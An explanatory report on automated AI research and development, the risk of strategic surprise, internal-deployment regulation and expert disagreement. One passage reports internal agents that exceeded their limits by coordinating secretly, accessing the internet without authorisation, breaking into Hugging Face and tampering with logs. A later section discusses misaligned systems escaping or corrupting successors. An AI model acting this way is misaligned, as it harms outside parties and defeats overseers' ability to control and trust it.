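# Automated AI research and development: why it could produce strategic surprise, and how experts disagree about its speed

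## What automated AI research is

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. The term applies when a programmer at an AI company asks a chatbot to find a fault in training code. It would also apply to a company, so far hypothetical, in which AI systems choose the research questions, run the experiments and build the next model with no human involvement. Partial examples go back at least a decade. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists a 2016 project that used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks and a 2022 project that used it to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices. Since then, the practice has spread from isolated projects to daily work at the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

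Automated AI research attracts attention because it forms a loop in which a better AI system can help build one that is better still, and so on. Experts disagree about whether this loop will speed up AI progress sharply, speed it up a little, or run into some obstacle. Much of the disagreement is about what AI research consists of.

### The work and who does it

There is no agreed list of the tasks that make up AI research and development. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, divides the work between research scientists and research engineers, who do most of it. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, choose among ideas and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them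 for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains, collect data and build simulated environments for models to practise in. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), which draws on interviews with eight researchers and engineers conducted for the research organisation Epoch AI, divides the work more finely into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work.

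A hypothetical but ordinary project shows how these fit together. A team wants its company's next model to be better at fixing software bugs. One researcher has been reading about reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and the process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. She suspects that the variety of practice matters more than the quantity. She plans to train two copies of a small model, one on many attempts at a few programs and the other on a few attempts at many programs, and then compare them on programs that were in neither copy's training. Other teams want the same chips, so a manager has to decide whether the test is worth the computing time.

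Engineers then build the practice environments, each containing a program with a bug and an automatic test of the fix, and write the code that runs the training. The first run crashes overnight, and someone traces the error. The next run finishes with high scores, but a researcher reads the model's answers and finds that it often changed the test instead of fixing the bug. The team fixes the environments, repeats the comparison and finds a smaller but real gain. They take the result to the people who decide what goes into the next large training run, which can last three months or more. The team then uses the resulting model in its own work.

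Most of the hours in this story went on code, crashes and environments. Choosing the question and interpreting the suspicious scores took little time, but the project would have been worthless without them. Owen's interviewees likewise said that high-level planning took relatively few of their hours but was crucial to a project's productivity. Researchers use the term "research taste" for skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. An AI system could therefore take over most of a team's working hours while the pace of discovery still depended on people.

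### From coding assistant to full automation

Automation happens task by task, and a job can change a lot without disappearing. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research roughly from easiest to hardest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation (proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them), and strategy and leadership. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) describes a similar progression over an employee's career. A new employee is asked to fix an export button. With experience, the same person is given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out how to reach it alone. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on.

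An AI system's freedom within a task is a separate matter. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-level scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, called "AI collaborates", AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) do large chunks of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and join the pieces together. At AL4, the AI system leads and people supervise from a distance. The paper also distinguishes doing the work from reviewing it and from making decisions about it, which include setting the direction of research and approving steps such as an expensive training run. Full automation means that AI drives the whole process, including all three functions.

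Below that point, it is hard to tell assistance from replacement. One participant at the CSET workshop, an employee of a leading AI company, had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, far more than he could have created by himself. The tools did a research engineer's task but put no one out of work, since no one would have made a thousand environments by hand. Toner and colleagues do not draw a sharp line between helping researchers and replacing them because, they argue, real workflows mix the two in complicated ways.

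Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster whose milestones appear in Cunningham (2026), *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoids the difficulty by asking what would happen if a field lost either its people or its AI systems. AI systems reach "adequacy" in a field when they can just barely keep it going without people. They reach "parity" when removing them would slow progress more than removing all the humans would, and "supremacy" when productivity would rise if the humans left. These definitions are clear but hard to apply, because no company will remove all its researchers to test them.

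A company-wide average can also hide a complete loop, because AI systems may lead every task in one line of research while people stay slightly involved in most of the company's work. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report such cases separately. The use of AI can also lag behind its ability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that regulation or the slow spread of new methods might lead a company to keep employing people in research that AI could do equally well at equal cost.

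### Software, hardware and computing power

Better AI comes from advances in hardware and software. Hardware advances give a developer more or better chips. Software advances improve the data, algorithms, code and working methods, and range from a faster piece of training code to a new way of building models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) stress in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a developer can put an AI system with improved software back into research almost immediately, whereas hardware improvements usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Faster code can go into use the same day, but a better training method helps only after someone has trained a model with it, which takes months for a large model.

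The word "compute", short for computing power, covers several uses of the same chips:

- *Training compute* goes into producing a model.
- *Inference compute* goes into running a finished model, whether for customers or as an automated researcher.
- *Experimental compute* goes into testing research ideas, like the comparison of two small models above.

A company that automates its research has to divide its chips between running automated researchers and running experiments, because a chip cannot do both at once.

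Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It doubles when the computing needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple example in which better algorithms cut training time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, for models that match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at predicting text. This is a factor of about 2.5 per year. They add that a fuller account would include how well models perform useful tasks and whether the gains depend on a model's size.

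The efficiency of running models can improve at a different pace from the efficiency of training them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that, after allowing for better hardware, the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has been falling by a factor of a little over three each year, though this rests on the prices of a small set of models over a short period. More efficient training lets a company build its next model sooner or make it larger, while more efficient inference lets it run more copies of the model it already has.

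Two other measures track what models can do. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed this measure. According to Chan and colleagues, the time horizon on AI research tasks has grown from seconds in 2023 to hours or days. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model by combining many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that both measures have flaws. Neither shows why a model improved, because capability depends on training compute as well as algorithmic efficiency, and a score can rise simply because a company bought more chips.

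### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

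In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers later set out the reasoning as a series of premises, going from AI at least as intelligent as an average human, to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, to AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument depends most on the last step, which requires what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

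The thesis could be false even if every machine in the sequence designs a better one. Suppose that a 10% gain in intelligence allows a 5% gain in the next generation, which allows 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, as Good said it would be, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Good wrote "unquestionably" without addressing how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to design.

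The history of computer hardware gives a reason for caution here. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of a paper by Thorstad, a critic of the argument, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, but the evidence suggests that they gained far less. The example shows that a huge improvement in one input can produce a modest improvement in intelligence. It does not show how much a more intelligent designer could achieve, which is the subject of Chalmers's thesis.

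Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as a question about returns, meaning how much further improvement a given improvement leads to. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing from the analogy. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the pile's behaviour depends on how many new neutrons each one leads to on average. If that number is below one, the reaction dies away. The Chicago pile reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down.

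It doubled that slowly because a small share of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The corresponding quantity in AI research is the *generation time*, the time from an improved AI system to the better system it helps to build. Ord considers it a neglected part of the subject.

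Even the faster reaction would have grown exponentially, by the same percentage in every equal interval. Acceleration requires the percentage itself to rise. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from their models that Good's explosion may not follow if new ideas get harder to find or if a scarce input, such as human labour, compute or data, slows the loop. Chan and colleagues add slow processes, such as long training runs, to these possible constraints. How these forces balance has to be measured, because it cannot be worked out from Good's reasoning alone.

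### "Recursive self-improvement" and plainer terms

The usual name for the loop is "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s and may have coined. Early on, he applied it to a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. The term now also covers today's automated research, in which many people and many AI agents instead build a new model that is separate from the old ones. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, from systems that revise their own answers to systems that conduct AI research. They complain that using the same terms for all of this work conflates quite different ambitions.

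People who discuss AI companies also differ in what they mean by the term. Two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sorted these meanings in a note for METR. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the term for any feedback in which models' capabilities affect how fast models improve. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Clark has also distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which the AI system designs its successor unaided, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies merely see their productivity compound. Ord deliberately uses the term for everything from slight AI assistance to full automation, including cases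 where the gains soon fade.

These differences can make two people appear to disagree when they do not. If a company automated all its research and progress then slowed because good ideas ran short, that would be recursive self-improvement under Favaro and Clark's definition but not Lambert's. Progress could also accelerate for a time while people still chose every research question. METR's economists stopped using RSI as a technical term to avoid this confusion, and a few narrower terms can replace it here.

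*Automated AI research* and *full automation*, as defined above, describe who or what does the work, not how fast AI progresses. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. An *intelligence explosion*, in Chan and colleagues' sense, is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It is a *software-driven intelligence explosion* if better algorithms, data and code alone produce it, with the stock of chips roughly fixed.

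Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more strictly, to mean capability that reaches infinity in a finite time. This describes a mathematical model and would be strange to forecast. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects it, and he shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Years of progress could happen in months without meeting the strict definition.

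## Why it could take governments, rivals and the public by surprise

If automated research compressed years of AI progress into months, people outside the company responsible might learn of it late. Toner and colleagues conclude that automated AI research is a potential source of "major strategic surprise". In their scenario, research speeds up enormously in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside and suddenly have a very large impact. Participants in the July 2025 CSET workshop disagreed widely about how likely such an acceleration is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and calls for preparation now.

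Automated AI research and development could take governments, rivals and the public by surprise even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely. That possibility depends more on what outsiders can observe and how quickly they act than on the mathematics of growth.

### What makes a surprise strategic

*Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* traces the study of strategic surprise to Roberta Wohlstetter's work on the attack on Pearl Harbor. It also quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who says strategic surprise occurs when "the victim does not appreciate whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike". His definition covers only attacks by an adversary, but other unexpected changes have upset foreign policy just as badly. The Iranian revolution of 1979, for example, wrecked an American strategy that relied on the Shah to contain Soviet influence in the Persian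 Gulf.

The Atlantic Council's *The Challenge of Ascertaining a Strategic Surprise* (2017), a memo for US policymakers, offers a broader working definition of strategic surprise as any unanticipated development that erodes or ends prevailing strategic assumptions, undermines existing policy and demands a meaningful response. Many unexpected events don't meet this definition. The memo's example is the electoral defeat of Gambia's president, which surprised observers but did not upset anyone's strategy. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 does qualify, because it revealed what the United States could not yet do.

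In the Hoover Institution paper *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) adapt the idea to technology. They define a strategic technological surprise as a development that significantly and unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and therefore requires a major response, whether or not anyone intended it. They add that it is strategic only if it surprises people who make policy on the matter.

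*Strategic surprise* here means a development that overturns the assumptions governments or rivals have based their plans on and leaves them little time to respond. This shortage of time distinguishes AI from many older technologies. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, the printing press took about half a century to come into use across Europe, so rulers who failed to foresee its effects had decades to adjust.

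People can know that something is coming and still be surprised by when it comes. Betts called his 1980 article on sudden attacks "Surprise Despite Warning". US intelligence agencies knew about the Soviet atomic programme and estimated its progress, but the first Soviet test, in August 1949, came at least five years earlier than they had anticipated. AI companies have announced that they intend to automate their research, so a surprise would be about when it happens and on what scale.

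The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid for intelligence analysts, sorts more than two dozen historical cases into three types. Sudden hostile action, such as Pearl Harbor, is a deliberate attack by a single actor. In a system shock, such as the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, a complex system fails or changes abruptly without anyone planning it. A tectonic transformation, such as an industrial revolution, builds over years or decades. Its causes are usually widely known, but observers fail to grasp its scale until an event such as the atomic bomb exposes it. Automated AI research would most resemble a tectonic transformation, but an intelligence explosion would make the change happen as fast as a system shock.

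### The argument and its premises

Toner and colleagues' argument comes down to five premises:

- Companies use new models internally before they release them.
- Research can accelerate inside a company with few outward signs.
- The gains may compound, so that each improvement speeds up the next.
- Large effects appear outside only when someone puts the resulting systems to work there.
- Governments and other institutions respond more slowly than all this happens.

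Most of these factors are matters of degree. For example, outsiders miss little if a company releases each model a few weeks after its own staff start using it, but they could miss a great deal if it holds a model back for a year while its research accelerates.

### Internal use before release

The best-supported premise is that companies use new models internally before releasing them. Toner and colleagues heard at the workshop that researchers often begin using a model before the public can, and Chan and colleagues write that the systems relevant to automated research are used internally first. They cite a METR report of May 2026 in which OpenAI described agents that execute code as part of "training, evaluating, and securing future models". A company that already has such agents has a strong reason to give them its newest model as soon as it works.

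No one outside the companies knows how long the gap between internal and public models usually lasts. Toner and colleagues expect a company to keep its best model to itself for longer if automated research becomes important to its competitive position. But a company that withholds its best model gives up the income from selling it and may lose customers to a rival that releases something better. The gap will therefore become very long only if the commercial pressure to release weakens or the value of a private research tool rises.

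*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also describes several ways internal and public systems can differ even when they are built on the same model. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, whereas public versions have training and filters that make them refuse harmful ones. A company can give an internal system access to its private code and let it start training runs and direct other AI systems. It can also keep training the system on the company's own data, instead of keeping versions fixed as paying customers expect. An independent tester who evaluates the public product therefore learns only part of what the company can do with the model.

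### What outsiders could see

The claim that research could accelerate unnoticed is harder to establish. Langan Riekhof and Lin think that the emergence of a technology alone is now less likely to cause surprise, because innovation is open and academic papers, patents and commercial activity give plenty of early warning. Their main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek launched in 2025. It shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. Most AI researchers were not shocked, because they could follow Chinese progress in public sources. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the policymakers' surprise on too little contact between officials and researchers.

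The DeepSeek case is only a partial guide, because the warning signs came from work that Chinese researchers and companies had made public. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use does not produce the signals that a product on the market does, such as user reports, press coverage and tests by independent researchers, and that outsiders learn about it only when the company chooses to disclose information. This claim is too strong for AI companies in 2026, because outsiders can observe other signals, though each has limits.

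The most obvious source of information about progress is the companies' own publicity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has announced goals of an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development carried out by AI systems, with people supervising only from a distance, had risen from 1% in March to 26% in August, figures that Chan and colleagues cite. A delay of a few weeks is short for corporate disclosure, but the company chose what to measure and when to publish, and it could stop if the figures began to help its competitors. Chan and colleagues describe voluntary reporting across the industry as incomplete and uneven.

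Employees are another source of information. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, and a dramatic change in so many people's daily work would be hard to keep quiet. Kwon and Casper are less confident in whistleblowers, who must recognise a problem, understand that regulators would care about it and accept a risk to their careers. As AI systems take over research, each project also needs fewer people, so there are fewer potential witnesses.

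A software-driven intelligence explosion would not need new data centres, which are too large to build unnoticed. An existing data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are serving customers or running automated researchers. If a company moved a large share of its computing to research, customers might notice slower service or higher prices, but they could easily attribute this to growing demand.

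The last source of reassurance is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, whose title puts open models four months behind the best closed ones. If that lag persisted, outsiders could soon examine most of what the leading companies had achieved. But outsiders can only compare open models with closed models they are able to test, so the comparison leaves out the time a closed model spends in internal use before release. If the leader accelerated, a constant lag in time would also mean a growing gap in capability. At ten times today's pace, four months would contain as much progress as forty months do now.

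Complete secrecy therefore looks unlikely. Outsiders would probably know that AI systems were doing more of the research, but they might not know how much this had sped it up or whether the pace was still rising. That uncertainty would be enough to cause a surprise like the one in 1949. Toner and colleagues doubt that better data would resolve it, because people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau can both explain away evidence against their view.

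### From the company to the outside world

The most disputed part of the argument is whether the gains would compound. But even if they compounded for only a year, they could take governments by surprise by producing systems that had been expected to be a decade away.

The premise about outside effects is also uncertain. A system that is very good at AI research might be poor at everything else until someone collects data from another field and lets it learn by trial and error. Toner and colleagues point out that the main effects on the world would then come some time after the automation of an AI company, and that governments could use this delay to respond. But they can do so only if they know the delay has begun. Otherwise, the company has longer to improve its systems before anyone else reacts.

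An internal AI system can also affect the outside world before its developer decides to release it. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, roughly 1,200 of its internal agents were supposed to complete tests of their hacking skills in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get private information. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. Although they were not conducting AI research, the case shows that the first outward sign of a powerful internal system could be an accident. Such an accident would make the surprise come earlier, but it might also make it smaller, since governments would then start asking what else the company was running.

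### How quickly institutions respond

Legislation is slow compared with AI research. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's main law on advanced AI, in December 2025, but it does not take effect until January 2027. Anthropic's reported rise from 1% to 26% took less than half that time. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, as saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" in response to a proposal that would stop states from passing certain AI laws for three years.

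Slow law-making would matter less if officials could see trouble coming and prepare. Langan Riekhof and Lin's review of past surprises gives four reasons why they often fail to. An adversary may deceive them. They may dismiss the signs because they assume the event cannot happen, as American analysts did before the Tet Offensive of 1968. More urgent business may distract them from an unlikely danger, as it did before COVID-19. The relevant facts may also be scattered among organisations that do not share them, as they were before the attacks of September 11th, 2001. The last three reasons could apply even if AI companies deceived no one. Officials used to steady progress may expect it to continue, and trade secrecy keeps the facts scattered even when companies are not specifically hiding them from the government.

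People responsible for warning may also be reluctant to do so. The CIA's training aid lists fear of being wrong, of raising false alarms and of annoying superiors as reasons. Proctor (2024), a research fellow at the US National Intelligence University, found surprisingly little agreement among American intelligence agencies about how to define warning. According to an essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, the "orthodox" school, to which Betts belongs, treats surprise as inherent in an international system governed partly by chance. If that is right, better monitoring can make a surprise less likely but cannot rule it out, so governments also need plans for when monitoring fails.

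Officials can take time to understand an event even after it has happened. The Atlantic Council's memo cites the protests in Tunisia in December 2010, which surprised the US government but became strategically important only when they spread to Egypt the following month. An accelerating AI research programme could look equally minor at first, like a string of good quarterly results at one company.

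Governments do sometimes respond quickly. The United States created the Advanced Research Projects Agency in 1958, the year after Sputnik. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of the House of Representatives from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is meant to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised, but it is untested. Even a response within a year, like the one to Sputnik, would be slow in an intelligence explosion.

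### Who would be surprised

Automated AI research would surprise some people far more than others. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues wrote that the idea was widespread among the leading developers but "almost unheard of" in many other circles. The public does pay attention to AI. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But people can worry about data centres, jobs or deepfakes without having heard that AI systems do research.

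Within a government, a specialist agency that tests advanced models might see an acceleration early while the ministers who would have to act on it remained unaware. This happened with DeepSeek, when the knowledge existed but did not reach policymakers. A government with no leading AI company in its territory would be at a greater disadvantage, because it would have little legal power over the companies and few informal contacts with their staff.

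A rival state that saw only fragments of another country's AI research could also wrongly conclude that an intelligence explosion was under way. Langan Riekhof and Lin count Iraq's missing weapons of mass destruction as a strategic surprise, because US intelligence had assessed in 2002 that the weapons programmes continued and troops then found no evidence of them. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could tempt rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. Secrecy could therefore cause a crisis even if the research had hardly accelerated.

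The company would know the most, but it could be surprised too. Its managers would know how many chips were running automated researchers and how the latest model scored on tests, but they might not understand the research. Toner and colleagues note that people already struggle to fully understand what today's AI systems produce. They expect automated research to produce fewer results in a form that people can follow, and to leave less time to review them. In the Hugging Face incident, agents acted outside their intended scope on the internal systems of one of the best-informed companies in the industry.

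### Three channels of harm

How much a surprise would matter depends on what the new systems could do. Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could significantly increase the risks from advanced AI, and give reasons why the effects might be milder.

Capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt to them. In computer security, Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI systems, although human procedures might slow defenders down. Biology favours attackers more, because even if AI helped to design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, a virus spreads by itself, whereas a vaccine has to be manufactured, distributed and given to people one at a time. Models able to help make biological weapons could also arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

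However, AI systems may become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they do so in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time. A new weapon that needs a factory would face the same delays as a new vaccine, so attackers would have the greatest advantage where an attack needs little physical work and the defence needs a lot.

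People could also lose oversight of AI systems and then control over them. Researchers who no longer do the research have fewer chances to notice faults and eventually lose the expertise to fix them. Other AI systems could do the checking, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and report that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could corrupt the development of its successors or escape from the environment in which the company runs it. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that escape is possible, but not that an AI system has corrupted a successor. Chan and colleagues add that AI could also accelerate safety research, though this would help only if companies waited for the results before building the next system.

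Finally, automated AI research and development could erode checks on power. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks within and between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. People with privileged or secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers. Later, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people to cooperate, making it easier to seize or keep power. Some of these checks could survive if capabilities spread to other countries and companies, and advances in fields that favour defence could even make the world more stable.

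Secrecy matters to a different degree in each case. Society could fail to adapt even if a company published everything it did, because the problem is speed. For someone who wants power, a hidden lead is much more useful than a known one, since rivals, courts and legislatures can prepare for what they know about. Oversight falls between these two cases, because outside experts could catch faults that a company had missed, but only if they had access to its internal systems and enough time to study them.

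### What existing law would reveal

Several laws already deal with developers' internal use of their AI models, and together they would give governments some warning. Kwon and Casper compared the main American and European rules as of January 2026. The most explicit, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models cover internal use less directly, through a rule about systems that a company puts into service for its "own use".

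| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| When a company must review internal risks | Before it uses a model "extensively" internally | Before it uses a model "extensively" internally | Throughout the life of a model that poses systemic risk |
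| What regulators regularly receive | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk assessments | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk assessments | A high-level safety framework, with detailed reports when a model goes on the market |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Required even if the company never releases the model |

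Oversight can miss internal research in several ways. Neither American state defines "extensively", so a company has to decide when its research depends on a model it is still developing. The quarterly documents summarize risk without giving the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to check them. Quarterly reporting might also be too slow. If AI progress ran at ten times today's pace, the three months between reports would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now.

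The European rules are uncertain in a different way. Kwon and Casper read the exemption for scientific research as not covering a company that uses AI to speed up the development of commercial models. They also cite a recital, or explanatory clause, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Yet they conclude that, for a purely internal model, regulators would mainly see the general framework, because the detailed reports depend on placing a model on the market. It is unclear how these readings fit together, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that important boundaries of the Act are untested.

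Regulators also need to know which developers and systems to examine. New York requires large developers to register every two years, but the register lists companies, not the systems they run internally. The state's act also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. California has no register, but it protects employees who report concerns if they are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. New York's act did not include this protection in the version that Kwon and Casper examined.

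The larger gap is in what the reports must cover. The laws require companies to report on catastrophic risk and serious incidents. Chan and colleagues find that the existing rules either cover the internal use of AI for research inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report. A company could therefore describe its safety procedures accurately every quarter without telling the regulator what share of its research AI systems were doing or how quickly its algorithms were improving. Those facts would give early warning of an intelligence explosion.

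The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a June 2nd executive order that directs agencies to create a voluntary scheme. Under it, developers can give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. The timing of the access period depends on when a company shares a model with others, so the company could use the model in its own research for months before the period began. A bill introduced in November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require government review before a covered model's first release or deployment.

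The bill closest to the subject is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19th, Trahan outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the revision would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The revision's full text was still unpublished at the end of November.

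## What experts have said at workshops, in interviews and in surveys

Researchers have used workshops, interviews and forecasting panels to find out what well-informed people expect from automated AI research. Most of these exercises involved fewer than thirty people, whom the organisers invited or found through their own contacts. The results are therefore better evidence of why experts hold their views than of how common each view is.

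### Where opposing camps agree

The CSET workshop of July 2025 brought together AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society for a day and a half behind closed doors. Toner and colleagues give no headcount or tally of opinions, but the participants they name include people with publicly opposed views. Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and far surpass humans within a single year. Sayash Kapoor co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay predicting that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

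Besides the warning of strategic surprise, Toner and colleagues published four main findings in January 2026:

- Leading companies already use AI to speed up their research, and they use it more as models improve.
- Experts disagree about whether progress will accelerate or plateau, and new data may not settle the matter.
- Better indicators of automation would still be valuable.
- Well-designed transparency measures could provide them, whereas outsiders now depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

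Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and calls for preparation, but people can agree on this and still differ widely on how likely it is. One participant could give it a 2% chance and another 80%, and both could want governments to prepare. Participants generally wanted more transparency, but they differed over whether to make it compulsory and how much companies should tell the public rather than only the government. Some who had worked in government praised the companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties could discourage this by giving company lawyers more say over what to disclose.

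Participants with strong views on the pace of progress fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress towards extensive automation and very advanced AI. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of humans in some important areas. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed, and Toner and colleagues describe four:

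- *Explosion:* AI does a growing share of the research, and the boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and then a thousandfold. Faster progress soon removes any remaining bottlenecks, and human involvement falls towards zero.
- *Fizzle:* AI also does a growing share of the research, but the results are too small to keep the improvements compounding. Capabilities level off fairly early.
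- *Amdahl's law:* AI automates some tasks, such as coding, but not others, such as devising whole research programmes. The remaining tasks limit overall progress, just as the slowest part of a computer system limits the benefit of speeding up the rest, which is the principle that gives this picture its name.
- *Expanding pie:* As AI takes over existing tasks, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Progress may be very rapid, but people remain central to it.

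Someone who knew only that AI was doing more of the work each year could not tell an explosion from a fizzle.

Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent the workshop looking for a strongly held disagreement about the next few years and were surprised not to find one. Carlini then brought in Larsen's co-authors Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland and Kapoor's co-author Arvind Narayanan. The resulting joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk in November 2025 and lists eleven points that both camps accept.

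The article defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Both camps expect that, until strong AGI exists, automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. They also agree that the world would not be "normal" if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. None of them expects it before 2029, though the *AI 2027* camp only barely agrees. Both camps think AI systems could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

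Both camps want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

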